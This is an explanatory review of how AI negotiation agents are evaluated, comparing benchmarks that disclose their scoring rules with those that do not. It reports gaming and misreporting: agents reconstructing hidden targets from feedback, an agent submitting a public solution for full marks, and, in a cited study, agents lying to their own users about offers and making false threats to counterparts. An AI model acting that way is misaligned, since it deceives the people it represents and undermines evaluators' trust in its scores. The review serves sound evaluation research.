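# Telling AI negotiators how they will be scored: optimization-aware and baseline one-shot evaluation compared

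## What a negotiating agent can be told about its score

An AI negotiator is a program, now usually a large language model working from a prompt, that bargains on someone's behalf over a price or the terms of a contract. Researchers test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of bargaining scenarios with a formula that turns the outcomes into a score. The agent being tested might buy a camera from another model, haggle with a scripted program, or negotiate a job offer with a business student.

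Benchmarks differ in how much the agent learns about the scoring formula. In some, the agent gets only a role, a spending limit and a single attempt. In others, the evaluator also gives it the formula, reports its results after each negotiation so that it can change tactics, or trains it with the score as the reward. Agents that know more about the score often score higher, but the increase is hard to interpret. The agent may have become better at bargaining, may only have learned what the evaluator wanted, or may have learned which outcomes the formula overvalues.

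### One camera, several scores

Suppose a seller asks $550 for a camera that cost $400, and the buyer will pay at most $500. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) includes a model buyer's private reasoning about a deal at $450, with calculations that fit these figures.

The buyer's reservation value, the worst price it can accept without being worse off than with no deal, is $500. The seller's is $400. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal, and this $100 range is called the zone of possible agreement. Oh and colleagues set every asking price above the buyer's reservation value so that the buyer has to negotiate.

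A utility function gives a number to every possible outcome for one party, with higher numbers being better. For the camera's buyer, the obvious function is 500 minus the price, and for the seller it is the price minus 400. Both get zero if the talks fail. At $450, each side's utility is 50. Surplus is what a party gains from a deal compared with having no deal. Here it is also 50, but it differs from utility when walking away is worth something. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark adapted from MBA negotiation courses, subtracts each side's walk-away payoff from its utility. A candidate who takes a job worth 70 points while holding another offer worth 60 has a surplus of 10.

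When price is the only issue, the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves. Negotiating several terms can increase the combined surplus, because one side may care most about salary and the other about the start date. Zhu and colleagues therefore track both the combined surplus and each side's share of it. In their study, 23 pairs of business students negotiating a job offer reached, on average, 87% of the largest combined surplus available.

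The simplest measure is the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, but it is not very informative about strong models. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen language models through 1,800 simulated price negotiations each on the benchmark TERMS-Bench. Where a deal was possible, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3%. Yet Doubao captured an average of 52% of the zone of possible agreement, and Claude 69%. A high deal rate can also be a fault. If the camera's buyer had a limit of $380, no price would suit both sides, and any agreement would leave at least one of them with a loss. A third of the 1,800 episodes have no price that suits both sides, and Zhang and colleagues count any agreement in them as an error.

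The scoring rule is the evaluator's formula for turning negotiations into a score, and it may differ from the agent's own utility function. (Statisticians also use the term for formulas that grade probability forecasts, such as the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened. Zhang and colleagues use one of those as well, to grade the agents' beliefs about the counterpart, the party on the other side, rather than the deal.) Sensible scoring rules can give the same deal very different scores. *NegotiationGym* (Mangla, Hokamp and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for simulated bargaining, uses one formula for the buyer's private utility and another for how the two sides divided the money. The table applies both formulas and two simpler rules to the camera at $450.

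| Scoring rule for the buyer | Calculation | Score | Needs the seller's cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars below the buyer's limit | 500 − 450 | 50 | No |
| Fraction of the limit saved (Mangla and colleagues) | 50 / 500 | 0.10 | No |
| Share of the zone of possible agreement (Zhang and colleagues) | 50 / 100 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Share of the gap between asking price and cost (Mangla and colleagues) | 100 / 150 | 0.67 | Yes |

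A scoring rule can also ignore most of an agent's payoff. In the six-party game that *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) reruns, each party has a private score for every possible deal and a minimum score it should reach, but the main measure is the percentage of 20 games that end in an acceptable deal. By that measure, an agent that gives away everything above its minimum does as well as one that bargains hard.

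### Four kinds of information about a score

An agent that "sees the scoring rule" could have any of four kinds of information.

A negotiating agent may know only its own payoffs. The camera's buyer knows that $500 is the limit and that each dollar below it is a dollar gained. For a contract with many terms, the evaluator may instead supply a table of points. Payoffs describe what the agent's side wants, but not how the evaluator will calculate the overall score: whether failed talks count as zero, whether a large bargain on one item makes up for a lost sale on another, and what the formula divides by.

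The evaluator may also disclose the scoring formula. Oh and colleagues include theirs, with its weights, in the buyer's prompt. The buyer can then work out which trade-offs raise its score, but it still cannot calculate that score because the formula contains the seller's cost, which the buyer never sees. They instruct the buyer to make a reasonable assumption about that cost.

Instead of the scoring formula, an agent can be given the scores it produces and then another attempt. Mangla and colleagues have two models negotiate the sale of a laptop twenty times. After each sale, a third model, acting as a coach, reads the transcript and the utility that the coached side obtained, then adds one line of strategy to that side's prompt. The scores can also go to whoever tunes the agent. *VeRO* (2026), a framework in which one AI system rewrites another's prompts, tools and control code, specifies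 exactly which past results the tuning system may see and tests the finished agent on data kept out of the tuning. These restrictions are reasonable because enough feedback can reveal much of a hidden target. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the construction of another benchmark, EdgeBench, in which agents reconstructed hidden targets from the feedback they received.

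Knowing the counterpart's hidden values is different from knowing the scoring rule. A buyer who learns that the camera cost the seller $400 can offer $405 and hold firm, even if the negotiation isn't scored. People confuse the two because the seller's cost often appears in the scoring formula, as it does in half the rows of the table above.

Zhang and colleagues separate the two in an experiment. The tested model negotiates with a program that has a hidden reservation value, level of urgency and bargaining stance. Because the evaluator knows everything about the program, it can compute a near-optimal reference policy. The model is tested in three conditions, all scored the same way. In the first, it has to infer the hidden traits from prices and messages. In the second, it receives, each round, the exact probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to those traits. In the third, it is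 told the traits.

Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the ideal probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between its ordinary result and the reference policy. Revealing the actual traits then improved its result by another 130% of the gap, taking it past the reference, which is possible because the reference uses a coarse grid of prices. GPT-4o-mini had a much larger gap, and 98% of it remained after the experimenters had revealed everything. So the same disclosure can greatly improve one model's result and barely change another's, even when it includes nothing new about how the evaluator scores them.

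### Two protocols and their names

Under *baseline one-shot evaluation*, the agent gets a role and its private facts and negotiates each episode once, without the evaluator's formula or any feedback to learn from. Under *optimization-aware evaluation*, the agent, or whoever tunes it, has the formula or the scores it produces and can try to raise those scores. An agent that knows only its own payoffs is still under baseline evaluation. Access to the counterpart's hidden values does not distinguish the two protocols, since an evaluator could reveal them under either.

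Telling an agent its goal is hard to distinguish from telling it the scoring rule when its utility function and its score are the same number. For example, if the evaluator scores a buyer by how many dollars below its limit it pays, then instructing the buyer to save as many dollars as possible effectively gives it the scoring formula.

"Optimization-aware" is a description, and the field has no standard term. Mangla and colleagues use "optimization mode" to mean the choice of which side gets coaching.

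"One-shot" has the opposite problem, because it has too many established meanings. In the name of the baseline protocol, it means a single attempt at each episode, though an episode can run to many turns. Zhang and colleagues run each of their 1,800 episodes once per model, with up to ten rounds of offers in each. Game theorists use the word for a game that the same players play only once. In the one-shot Ultimatum Game, which appears in *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing, so the bargaining consists of a single offer. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) uses the related phrase "one-shot assessment metrics" for grading that misses the back-and-forth of a conversation. Prompt writers call a prompt one-shot if it contains one worked example. The buyer's prompt in Oh and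 colleagues has one, a sample reply that answers a price of $450 with an offer of $400, so it is one-shot in that sense with or without the formula.

Readers of a published result cannot always tell which protocol produced it. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) graded eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks and four on older static tests on how fully they describe their evaluations. Each paper could get 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five fields: the identity of the benchmark, the setup around the model, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models, so readers cannot use it to check whether a score came from one attempt or the best of many. None fully specified the setup around the model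 either, which includes the system prompt, where a disclosed scoring formula would normally appear.

The audit is a pilot in which one person did the grading in one pass, and its sample contains no negotiation benchmark. A low grade means that details are missing, which can happen even with a careful experiment. The schema of Moghadasi and Ghaderi also accepts a hash of the system prompt, a short code that identifies a text without showing it, so a paper could satisfy that entry without readers being able to tell whether the agent had the formula.

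### Where a higher score can come from

An instruction to get a good price leaves open how much risk to take. Suppose the camera's seller comes down to $490. The buyer can accept, or demand $420 and risk losing the deal. If the evaluator scores by share of the zone, with zero for failed talks, accepting earns 0.1 and a deal at $420 earns 0.8, so demanding $420 scores higher on average if the seller agrees more than one time in eight. If the evaluator scores by deal rate, the buyer should accept at once. A buyer that does not know the rule has to guess, and its baseline score partly reflects that guess. Disclosing the formula removes the need to guess, which can raise the score even if the agent is no better at bargaining.

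The prompt may also make the model reason more. A prompt with a formula usually includes instructions to estimate, compare and plan, and these might help even without the formula. Oh and colleagues have some evidence of this from a second prompt, which has no formula but asks the buyer to consider the seller's likely cost, how flexible the seller seems, and how the seller will react to the next offer. They report substantial improvement from this prompt too. The check isn't fully independent, because they had a model draft the second prompt after reading negotiations by buyers who had the formula.

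In a cleaner comparison, Zhu and colleagues left the scoring alone and gave each model a scaffold of extra prompts and program steps that made it track the state of the talks and plan each round. Two copies of the same model then negotiated the job offer. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.800 to 0.903 of the largest possible joint surplus, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.754 to 0.860. GPT-5 rose only from 0.960 to 0.970. A model that starts low can therefore gain about a tenth of the scale from planning steps alone, and in an experiment that compares a formula prompt with a bare one, such a gain will look like an effect of the formula.

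The least welcome explanation is benchmark gaming, in which the agent raises its score in ways that do not reflect the skill the evaluator meant to measure. The scoring rule in the last row of the camera table shows how this could happen. It divides the difference between asking price and final price by the difference between asking price and cost. Had the seller opened at $650, the same $450 deal would score 0.80 instead of 0.67, though the buyer would have saved no more money. A buyer that noticed this could focus on getting the seller to open high. Mangla and colleagues prevent this by drawing the asking price at random before the talks begin, but a benchmark that let the seller choose its opening price during the talks would be open to such gaming.

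This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The law is more often worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Shao and colleagues give auditors a way to check this worry. On their account, a score supports a claim about a skill only if the protocol keeps that skill necessary for success. When an agent has found a shortcut, they measure the inflation as its score with the shortcut minus its score on the same task without it. In an audit of 15 agent benchmarks, their paired comparisons gave differences of 0.45 to 1.00. One agent, for example, got full marks for a sorting problem by submitting a solution that was already public. A price negotiation has no published answer to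 copy, so its scores may well be inflated less. Shao and colleagues add that using what the protocol makes available is not a fault in itself, and that whether it spoils the measurement depends on what the protocol was meant to test. A buyer that reads a disclosed formula and then bargains harder for a lower price is doing what the evaluator asked.

### Comparing the disclosed metric with a held-out one

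Programming benchmarks can already measure how much an agent games its tests. *SpecBench* (2026) uses the gap between a coding agent's pass rate on tests it can see and its pass rate on tests the evaluator keeps hidden. For a database, Shao and colleagues describe visible tests that check each command separately and hidden tests that check commands in combination.

The version for negotiation described here is an original analysis that none of these papers proposes. An evaluator would run the same agent on the same scenarios under both protocols, then measure how much the agent gains on two metrics. The disclosed metric is the one in the agent's prompt or feedback. The held-out metric measures the same negotiations but was never shown to the agent or used to tune it.

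| Disclosed metric | Held-out metric | What this suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Better bargaining, or a clearer goal that helps on both | The two metrics may overlap, for instance if both contain the price |
| Rises | Stays flat | A better fit to the formula | The held-out metric may have no room to rise, like a deal rate near 100% |
| Rises | Falls | The agent gives up something the formula ignores | The user may be happy with that trade |
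| Stays flat | Stays flat | The agent could not use the information | It may have been near its ceiling already, or the runs may be too few to show a gain |

Suppose the camera's buyer negotiates 100 sales. Without the formula, it closes 90 of them at an average of $460. With the formula, which rewards its share of the zone and gives zero for failed talks, it closes 70 at an average of $430. Its score rises from 0.36 to 0.49, but the deal rate, which nobody mentioned to it, falls from 90% to 70%, and the two sides' combined surplus falls from $9,000 to $7,000. The buyer's owner is $1,300 better off and would call this better negotiating, but a marketplace operator who depends on completed sales would not. We can't tell from these figures which of them is right, only that the agent gave up deals to get a higher score.

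The held-out metric should respond to bargaining skill and share as little arithmetic as possible with the disclosed formula. Joint surplus meets both criteria in a contract with several terms, and the agent's results against a new counterpart might too. Zhu and colleagues also measure how often the agent lies. This can reveal a harm that no payoff formula captures, but a low rate of lying is not evidence of skill.

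If both metrics rise, the cause could be either a clearer goal or more reasoning. To tell which, the evaluator needs a third condition in which the prompt gives the same instructions to estimate and plan but omits the formula. Any further gain from adding the formula comes from knowing how the score is calculated.

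## Agents that must guess what their user wants: Anthropic's Project Swap

Even under baseline evaluation, an agent usually knows its own payoffs, as the camera's buyer knows its $500 limit. People who give an agent a task seldom state what they want so exactly, and Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is an experiment in trading without that information. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had employees in six offices each bring in a book they wanted to give away. Claude agents then traded the books for them. The aim was for everyone to take home a summer read they would enjoy.

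Each participant first chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Their agent then pitched, haggled and struck deals with other people's agents on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books by how well each suited their interests, and Anthropic used the rankings to score how well each agent represented its person. The rankings served the same purpose as a table of points in other benchmarks, except that the agent had to infer them from a short conversation.

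### What 61% agreement amounts to

Anthropic found that the agent's ranking of ten books and the person's own ranking put the same book ahead in 61% of pairs. A random ranking would agree on half. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents got 27 or 28 right, compared with 22 or 23 by chance.

For any one reader, a score of 61% is hard to tell from luck, because about one in five random orderings of ten books would score at least that high. But chance would typically move the average for a hundred readers by only about one percentage point, so an average of 61% would be clear evidence that the agents knew something about what the readers wanted.

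An agent that ranked books by general popularity would probably beat 50% without ever meeting its person, because some books please most people. A score above 50% therefore would not show that an agent had learned its person's preferences from the chat. To measure what the five-minute chat contributed, an evaluator would need a second agent that ranks the same books without one.

The highest score an agent could reach is uncertain too. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help users construct their preferences as well as elicit them, which implies that a user may not arrive with a finished ranking. One of its test domains uses books from Goodreads. Each simulated reader starts with an incomplete list of wanted features, one short of what a language model would need to identify the target book. The reader's final choice depends on the agent's report and on the preferences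 the reader holds by the end of the conversation. If real readers are like this, someone who ranked the same ten books again a week later would reverse a few pairs, and no interviewer could have predicted which. Anthropic calls 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair, but the agent is still wrong about roughly two pairs in five.

### Wrong preferences and poor trades

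An agent swapping one book for another has to judge which of the two its person prefers. Suppose an agent made 100 swaps, each for a book it ranked higher, and was right 61% of the time, as it was in the rankings. Its person would be better off after 61 swaps and worse off after 39, a net gain of 22. With the true ranking, the net gain would be 100. The actual loss from ranking errors is probably smaller than in this example, because agents are most likely to confuse books that the person likes about equally, and because an agent can wait for trades where the person's preference is clear from the chat.

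Negotiating skill does not correct such errors. An agent that persuades another to trade away a thriller has done well only if its own user wanted the thriller. Anthropic reports that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants.

An evaluator could separate the two losses, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the best possible distribution of the books, by the readers' true rankings, is worth 100 points. If the agents traded perfectly but relied on their own mistaken rankings, the readers would get 60. The agents' actual trades give the readers 55. Missing information then accounts for 40 of the 45 lost points, and poor trading for 5.

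A more direct test would repeat the trading with each reader's true ranking in the agent's prompt. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) uses prompts of this kind in a simulated job market. The prompt gives a job seeker's agent a "True Preference List" of five companies and the goal of matching with a company as high on it as possible. It also lists the other job seekers' preferences and the companies' priorities. To isolate the effect of knowing the reader's true ranking, a book-swap test would have to leave out the other participants' preferences, because knowing those is a separate advantage. If the score were simply how highly the reader ranked the book they took home, giving the agent the ranking would come close to giving it the scoring rule.

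Agents that know their own side's values exactly can still lose a lot of value when they trade. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players know what each chip is worth to them. Three players each start with ten chips of each color, and there are two, three or four colors. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other color, each player gets a private value between $0.10 and $1.00. If one player values blue at $0.20 and another at $0.90, trading one blue chip for one green chip gains the first $0.30 and the second $0.40. Players take turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in all, and each player's payoff is the increase in the value of their chips.

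Qian and colleagues ran the game with 216 people and paid them according to their gains. They then replayed the same starting positions with language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and with Bayesian agents, which are programs that keep a probability for each set of values the other players might have. Every group contained only one kind of player. The researchers compared each group's total gain with the largest total possible without leaving any player worse off than at the start. In the three-color game, people reached 59% of that maximum and the language models could reach 62%. The Bayesian agents reached between 74% and 80%, depending on the number of colors.

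So the language models missed more than a third of the available gains even though they knew their own preferences exactly. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because players cannot see each other's values and have only nine proposals. But the Bayesian agents faced the same limits, so a better trader could have gained at least 12 points more. Both language models date from 2024, which may be why Anthropic's agents looked so much better at trading two years later.

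Qian and colleagues gave the language models two kinds of prompt. The baseline was deliberately simple, adapted from the instructions that the human players read. The refined version had the model generate several candidate proposals, then used a second call to choose among them. This let the model deliberate more, but with the same chip values, holdings and trading history. The Bayesian agents still had the highest surplus in every version of the game.

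The Bayesian agents' advantage came from asking for more. A Bayesian agent picks the proposal with the best combination of its own gain and the chance that someone accepts. For example, suppose a player values blue chips at $0.90 and is making an offer on the first turn, before anyone has revealed anything. Offering ten green chips for seven blue would gain the player $1.30, and at least one of the other two players should accept about 90% of the time, so the offer is worth $1.17 on average. Offering nine green for ten blue would gain $4.50, and although it will fail more than a third of the time, it is worth $2.82 on average. The language models made conservative offers that other language models usually accepted. When all the players are identical, one copy gains what another concedes, so this habit doesn't show up in the group's total. Against a tougher counterpart, conceding as much would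 cost the agent's user money.

### Changing the model and changing the instructions

After the live trading, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did.

An earlier Anthropic experiment, *Project Deal* (2026), had suggested the same thing. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then traded on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. In the version whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants later met to exchange the goods.

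Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The table compares the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku with the effect of telling the agent to bargain aggressively. One participant, for example, told their agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first."

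| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points (not significant) | +5.2 percentage points (not significant) |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | About +$1, allowing for asking prices (not significant) |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | +$0.56 (not significant) |

The differences between the models are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. However, the two estimates for the likelihood of selling an item are close, and neither is statistically significant, meaning they could plausibly be due to chance.

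The experiment was also much better at detecting an effect of the model than an effect of the instructions. Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same person's results with each. But participants chose their own instructions, so testing the effect of instructions meant comparing different people selling different things, and Claude decided from the interviews who counted as aggressive. The experiment could have missed a modest effect of instructions. Anthropic cites a conflicting result from Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents perform. The re-runs in Project Swap are stronger evidence because the experimenters changed the instructions themselves.

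A user's asking price gives an agent information about what the user values, while an instruction to haggle hard only describes how to bargain. Aggressive sellers in Project Deal received roughly $6 more per item, but the asking prices they had stated in their interviews were also about $26 higher on average. Almost all of the $6 difference was associated with those asking prices rather than with the tone of the bargaining. Perhaps the higher prices led the agents to hold out for more, or perhaps these sellers had better things to sell.

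A short interview can teach an agent what a user likes without revealing what he already owns. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard of the same model he already had. The agent had judged his preferences almost perfectly, but he had little use for a second one.

Participants were not good at noticing when their agents did badly. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. On a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed, they rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and of Haiku deals at 4.06. An evaluator who relied on satisfaction surveys would have concluded the models were about equally good. Rankings like those in Project Swap avoid this problem because people only report what they want and don't have to judge the bargaining.

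### When the agent can go back and ask

Each agent in Project Deal had one conversation with its user and then worked alone. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what changes if the user stays available. Eight models played seven bargaining games, which ranged from selling a bicycle to dividing camping supplies. The main comparison covered 11,200 negotiations. In each game, the user has private preferences or limits that determine the payout.

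The agent's prompt states these preferences when no user is present; otherwise, the agent has to ask the user for them. The user, played by the model GPT-5.6 Terra, talks to the agent before the negotiation, answers questions during it and must approve the final deal. The counterpart's agent runs on the same model as the agent being tested and never has a user. Pan and colleagues also tried two versions in which the user is present but contributes less.

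| Condition | What the user does | Change in payout |
|---|---|---|
| No user | Nothing; the preferences are in the prompt | (reference) |
| Full user | Talks before and during the negotiation, approves the deal | +13.7% |
| Opening conversation only | Talks beforehand, then gives fixed neutral replies | +7.0% |
| Passive user | Gives only fixed neutral replies, such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% |

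The agents with complete written preferences earned less than those that had to find them out, which looks like the opposite of Project Swap. But the simulated user has exact preferences and can state them in a sentence, so an agent loses little by having to ask. A reader with five minutes to explain their taste in books cannot be that precise. The game-by-game results fit this explanation. The payout rose by 36% in a simple sale, where the agent needs little more than a price limit. Pan and colleagues found no significant change in the two games closest to a book swap, where each side has its own values for several kinds of item.

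The written prompt would have given the agent everything the user can tell it, so better information about preferences can't explain the overall gain. The user may have pushed the agent to ask for more. Agents with a user made more aggressive opening offers on average, though not in every game. The user is also a capable language model, and its replies could amount to coaching. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gained 19.0%. GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6% with a copy of itself as the user, so advice from a stronger model can't be the full explanation. Claude Sonnet 5's gain of 1.7% was not significant. A human user who is vague, or shy about haggling, might help much less.

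The passive user's −0.3% suggests that a user's mere presence adds nothing to the payout. The figure is odd, though, because in the general setup an agent with a user does not see the written preferences, and an agent that knew nothing about its side's values should have done worse than a fully briefed one. Unless the passive user's agent got the preferences some other way, an agent may be able to do fairly well in these games by guessing.

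Having a user present did change how the agents behaved. A language model judge checked the transcripts for misconduct, such as telling the user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48, or threatening to go to other buyers in a game that has none. With a user present, misconduct toward the counterpart roughly doubled, and misconduct toward the user appeared in 14.3% of games. Some of the increase in misconduct toward the user is automatic, because an agent without a user has nobody on its own side to mislead.

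These effects persisted with the passive user and after Pan and colleagues controlled for conversation length. Having someone to report to seems to be enough to cause them, even though the user sees only its private exchange with the agent and never the messages between the two agents. The misconduct did not correlate with payouts, so an evaluator who scored only the deals would have missed it.

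## Benchmarks that give each side its own payoff table

Anthropic's book traders had to work out what their users wanted. Negotiation benchmarks usually give each agent a private table of points instead, so it can calculate what any deal is worth to its own side. Evaluators often report measures other than an agent's own points, such as the percentage of games that end in an acceptable deal or the combined gain of both sides.

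### Six parties and an airport

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) took an early version of this design from a classroom role-play exercise. A company that wants to build a project such as an airport negotiates with a funder and four other parties, some of which would benefit from the project and some of which want to restrict or stop it. They negotiate over five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has its own secret point values for the options, which add up to at most 100 for any deal, and a minimum total it needs to accept one.

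A deal passes if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including the company and the funder. About 55 of the 720 deals pass, or roughly one in 13. The agents take 24 turns in total, and then the company's agent makes a final offer, which decides whether the game counts as a success.

The agents' goals depend on the version of the game. In the cooperative version, Abdelnabi and colleagues tell every agent that any deal above its threshold is better than no deal, and that it should look for a balanced outcome that accommodates the others. In the greedy version, they tell one or more agents to maximize their own points while still aiming for an agreement. In the adversarial version, one agent tries to sabotage the talks by isolating another party, or to get as much as it can if a deal looks likely anyway.

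Abdelnabi and colleagues describe all three goals with one formula. An agent *i* looks for the deal that maximizes

w_i × S_i + the sum over the other parties of w_j × S*_j

where S_i is its own points for the deal, S*_j is its estimate of party *j*'s points, and the weights say how much it cares about each. A cooperative agent gives itself no more weight than it gives anyone else. A greedy agent gives itself far more, and a saboteur gives its victim a negative weight. The agents get these goals only as a description in words.

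All three versions use the same main score, the percentage of games in which the final deal passes. This is close to the cooperative agents' goal, but it conflicts with a greedy agent's instructions. A greedy agent that holds out for more points and makes the deal less likely to pass is pursuing the goal it was given, but doing so can only lower the success rate.

The success rate also depends heavily on how the agents reason, even when they have the same information. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-4 take up to five private steps before each message: calculate its own points for earlier offers, infer the others' preferences, generate three candidate deals, select one, and plan the next turn. They then removed some of the steps.

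| Steps in GPT-4's prompt | Final deal passes with at least five parties | Final deal satisfies all six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| All five | 15% | 10% |
| All but generating candidates | 45% | 5% |
| Calculate, infer, select | 28% | 4% |
| Infer, select, plan | 81% | 33% |
| Select, plan | 60% | 15% |

Every row uses the same payoffs and passing rule. With 20 games for each version, luck could explain the difference between 60% and 81%, but not the difference between 15% and 81%. Oddly, GPT-4 did better without recalculating its own points for every earlier offer. Perhaps the recalculation led it to focus on its own payoff, when the score depended on everyone else's.

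Abdelnabi and colleagues then tested other models with the best configuration they had found. The agents never saw the success rate, but the researchers used it to choose a prompt, which is a mild form of optimization-aware evaluation. The 81% is the best of six attempts, so it probably overstates GPT-4's performance a little. The choice of prompt also affects comparisons between models. GPT-3.5 did best with all five steps, at 20%, and reached no more than 14% with any other version.

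### Rerunning the games

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with a wider range of models, including smaller models such as GPT-4o mini and larger open-source models such as Qwen2.5-72B. They confirmed that models act greedily or sabotage the talks when prompted to, and that this hurts the group's results.

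They did not find support for the benchmark's main purpose, comparing the negotiating skill of different models objectively, because the models' performance was too inconsistent from one game to the next. They also found too little evidence that the games are diverse, since all five are about construction projects. These results come mostly from models weaker than those people would now choose as negotiators, but a ranking that changes with the game is a problem however skilled the models are.

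Some of the problems were in the evaluation code. According to Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, the prompts include a 10-point bonus for the company if all six parties agree, so the agents knew at least part of how the game rewards agreement. The evaluation program, however, lowered the company's threshold by 10 points whether or not the others agreed. Even an agent that understood its prompt perfectly would have had the wrong rule, and some deals could pass that should have failed. The program also used the company's last readable offer when its final one was invalid, which raised the success rate further.

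Each agent writes private notes and a public answer, separated by tags. Because of another bug, the program showed the notes to the other parties when a model left out the tags around its answer. This bug, rather than any agent's decision, caused most of the "leaks" of secret scores in the reruns.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added measures that the original benchmark did not report, to check that the models were not reaching deals at one party's expense. One is the payoff of the worst-off party. Another, Nash social welfare, is the product of the six parties' payoffs, so it falls sharply when one party gets very little.

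Under the five-party rule, a deal can pass even if one party gets nothing. If every threshold is 55, a deal worth 50 points to each of the six parties fails. A deal worth 60 points to each of five parties and nothing to the sixth has the same total, but it passes if the sixth party has no veto. Under the new measures, this second deal scores zero.

### Total pie and pie share

PieArena, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, has only two parties per negotiation and a more informative pair of measures. Each side's utility function and payoff for walking away are private, and the two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds. The study covers 13 models and more than 25,000 transcripts. Its scenarios include two job offers, the price of a building job, and a license for an invention that might not win regulatory approval.

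If s_1 and s_2 are the two sides' surpluses, the total pie is P = s_1 + s_2, and party *i*'s pie share is s_i / P. Zhu and colleagues usually divide the total pie by the largest one possible in the scenario, so a value of 1 means the two sides captured all the available surplus.

An agent can do very well for itself even when the two sides' combined payoff is small. In an invented example, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate over salary and start date, and both get zero if either walks away. The recruiter cares mostly about salary and the candidate mostly about starting late.

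| Deal | Recruiter | Candidate | Total pie | Candidate's pie share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low salary, early start | 80 | 10 | 90 | 11% |
| Low salary, late start | 60 | 70 | 130 | 54% |
| High salary, early start | 30 | 40 | 70 | 57% |
| High salary, late start | 10 | 100 | 110 | 91% |

The two sides earn the most combined points from a low salary and a late start, because each gets what it cares about most. But a recruiter maximizing its own points should also push for an early start. It then gains 20 points and the candidate loses 60, which reduces the combined total from 130 to 90. An evaluator who reports the combined total would therefore rate the recruiter's best possible result as poor.

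Pie share can also mislead because it can be higher in a deal that is worth less to the candidate. The candidate gets 57% of the pie with a high salary and an early start, and 54% with a low salary and a late start, but the second deal is worth 30 more points to the candidate. A candidate that knew it was scored on pie share, and cared only about its score, would take the first deal.

Zhu and colleagues report the total pie when two copies of the same model negotiate, because pie share is not very informative in that case. When different models negotiate, they rank the models by pie share. Neither measure is the payoff in the agent's own table.

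Zhu and colleagues publish the two prompts that make up their scaffold, and neither mentions the total pie or the pie share. One directs the agent to seek the "highest feasible value". They do not publish the role prompts, which every agent gets with or without the scaffold, and those could have mentioned the two measures. But when agents close a deal in the paper, they report what it is worth "to me", which fits a prompt about their own payoff. Even an agent that knew both formulas could not calculate either measure without the other side's private payoffs.

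Some models also failed to use the payoffs they had. After each job or licensing deal, Zhu and colleagues checked whether the agent had correctly calculated its own payoff. GPT-5.2 was right every time, but GPT-4.1 was right only 5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12% and Grok-3 15%. So an agent can have an exact payoff table and still not know what its deal is worth. But Zhu and colleagues found no link between calculating accurately and getting a larger share of the total value, possibly because an agent can tell which issues matter most without an exact total.

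### More planning with the same information

PieArena's scaffold has a model prepare more but gives it no information about the score. Before each message, the model updates a private summary of the offers so far, the other side's apparent priorities and its likely limits. It then writes a plan for the round, with a goal, tactics and a draft offer. The summary draws only on the transcript and the model's own instructions.

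Business students negotiating the job offer averaged 0.874 of the largest possible pie. When two copies of the same model negotiated it without the scaffold, three models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse. With the scaffold, five did better and none did worse.

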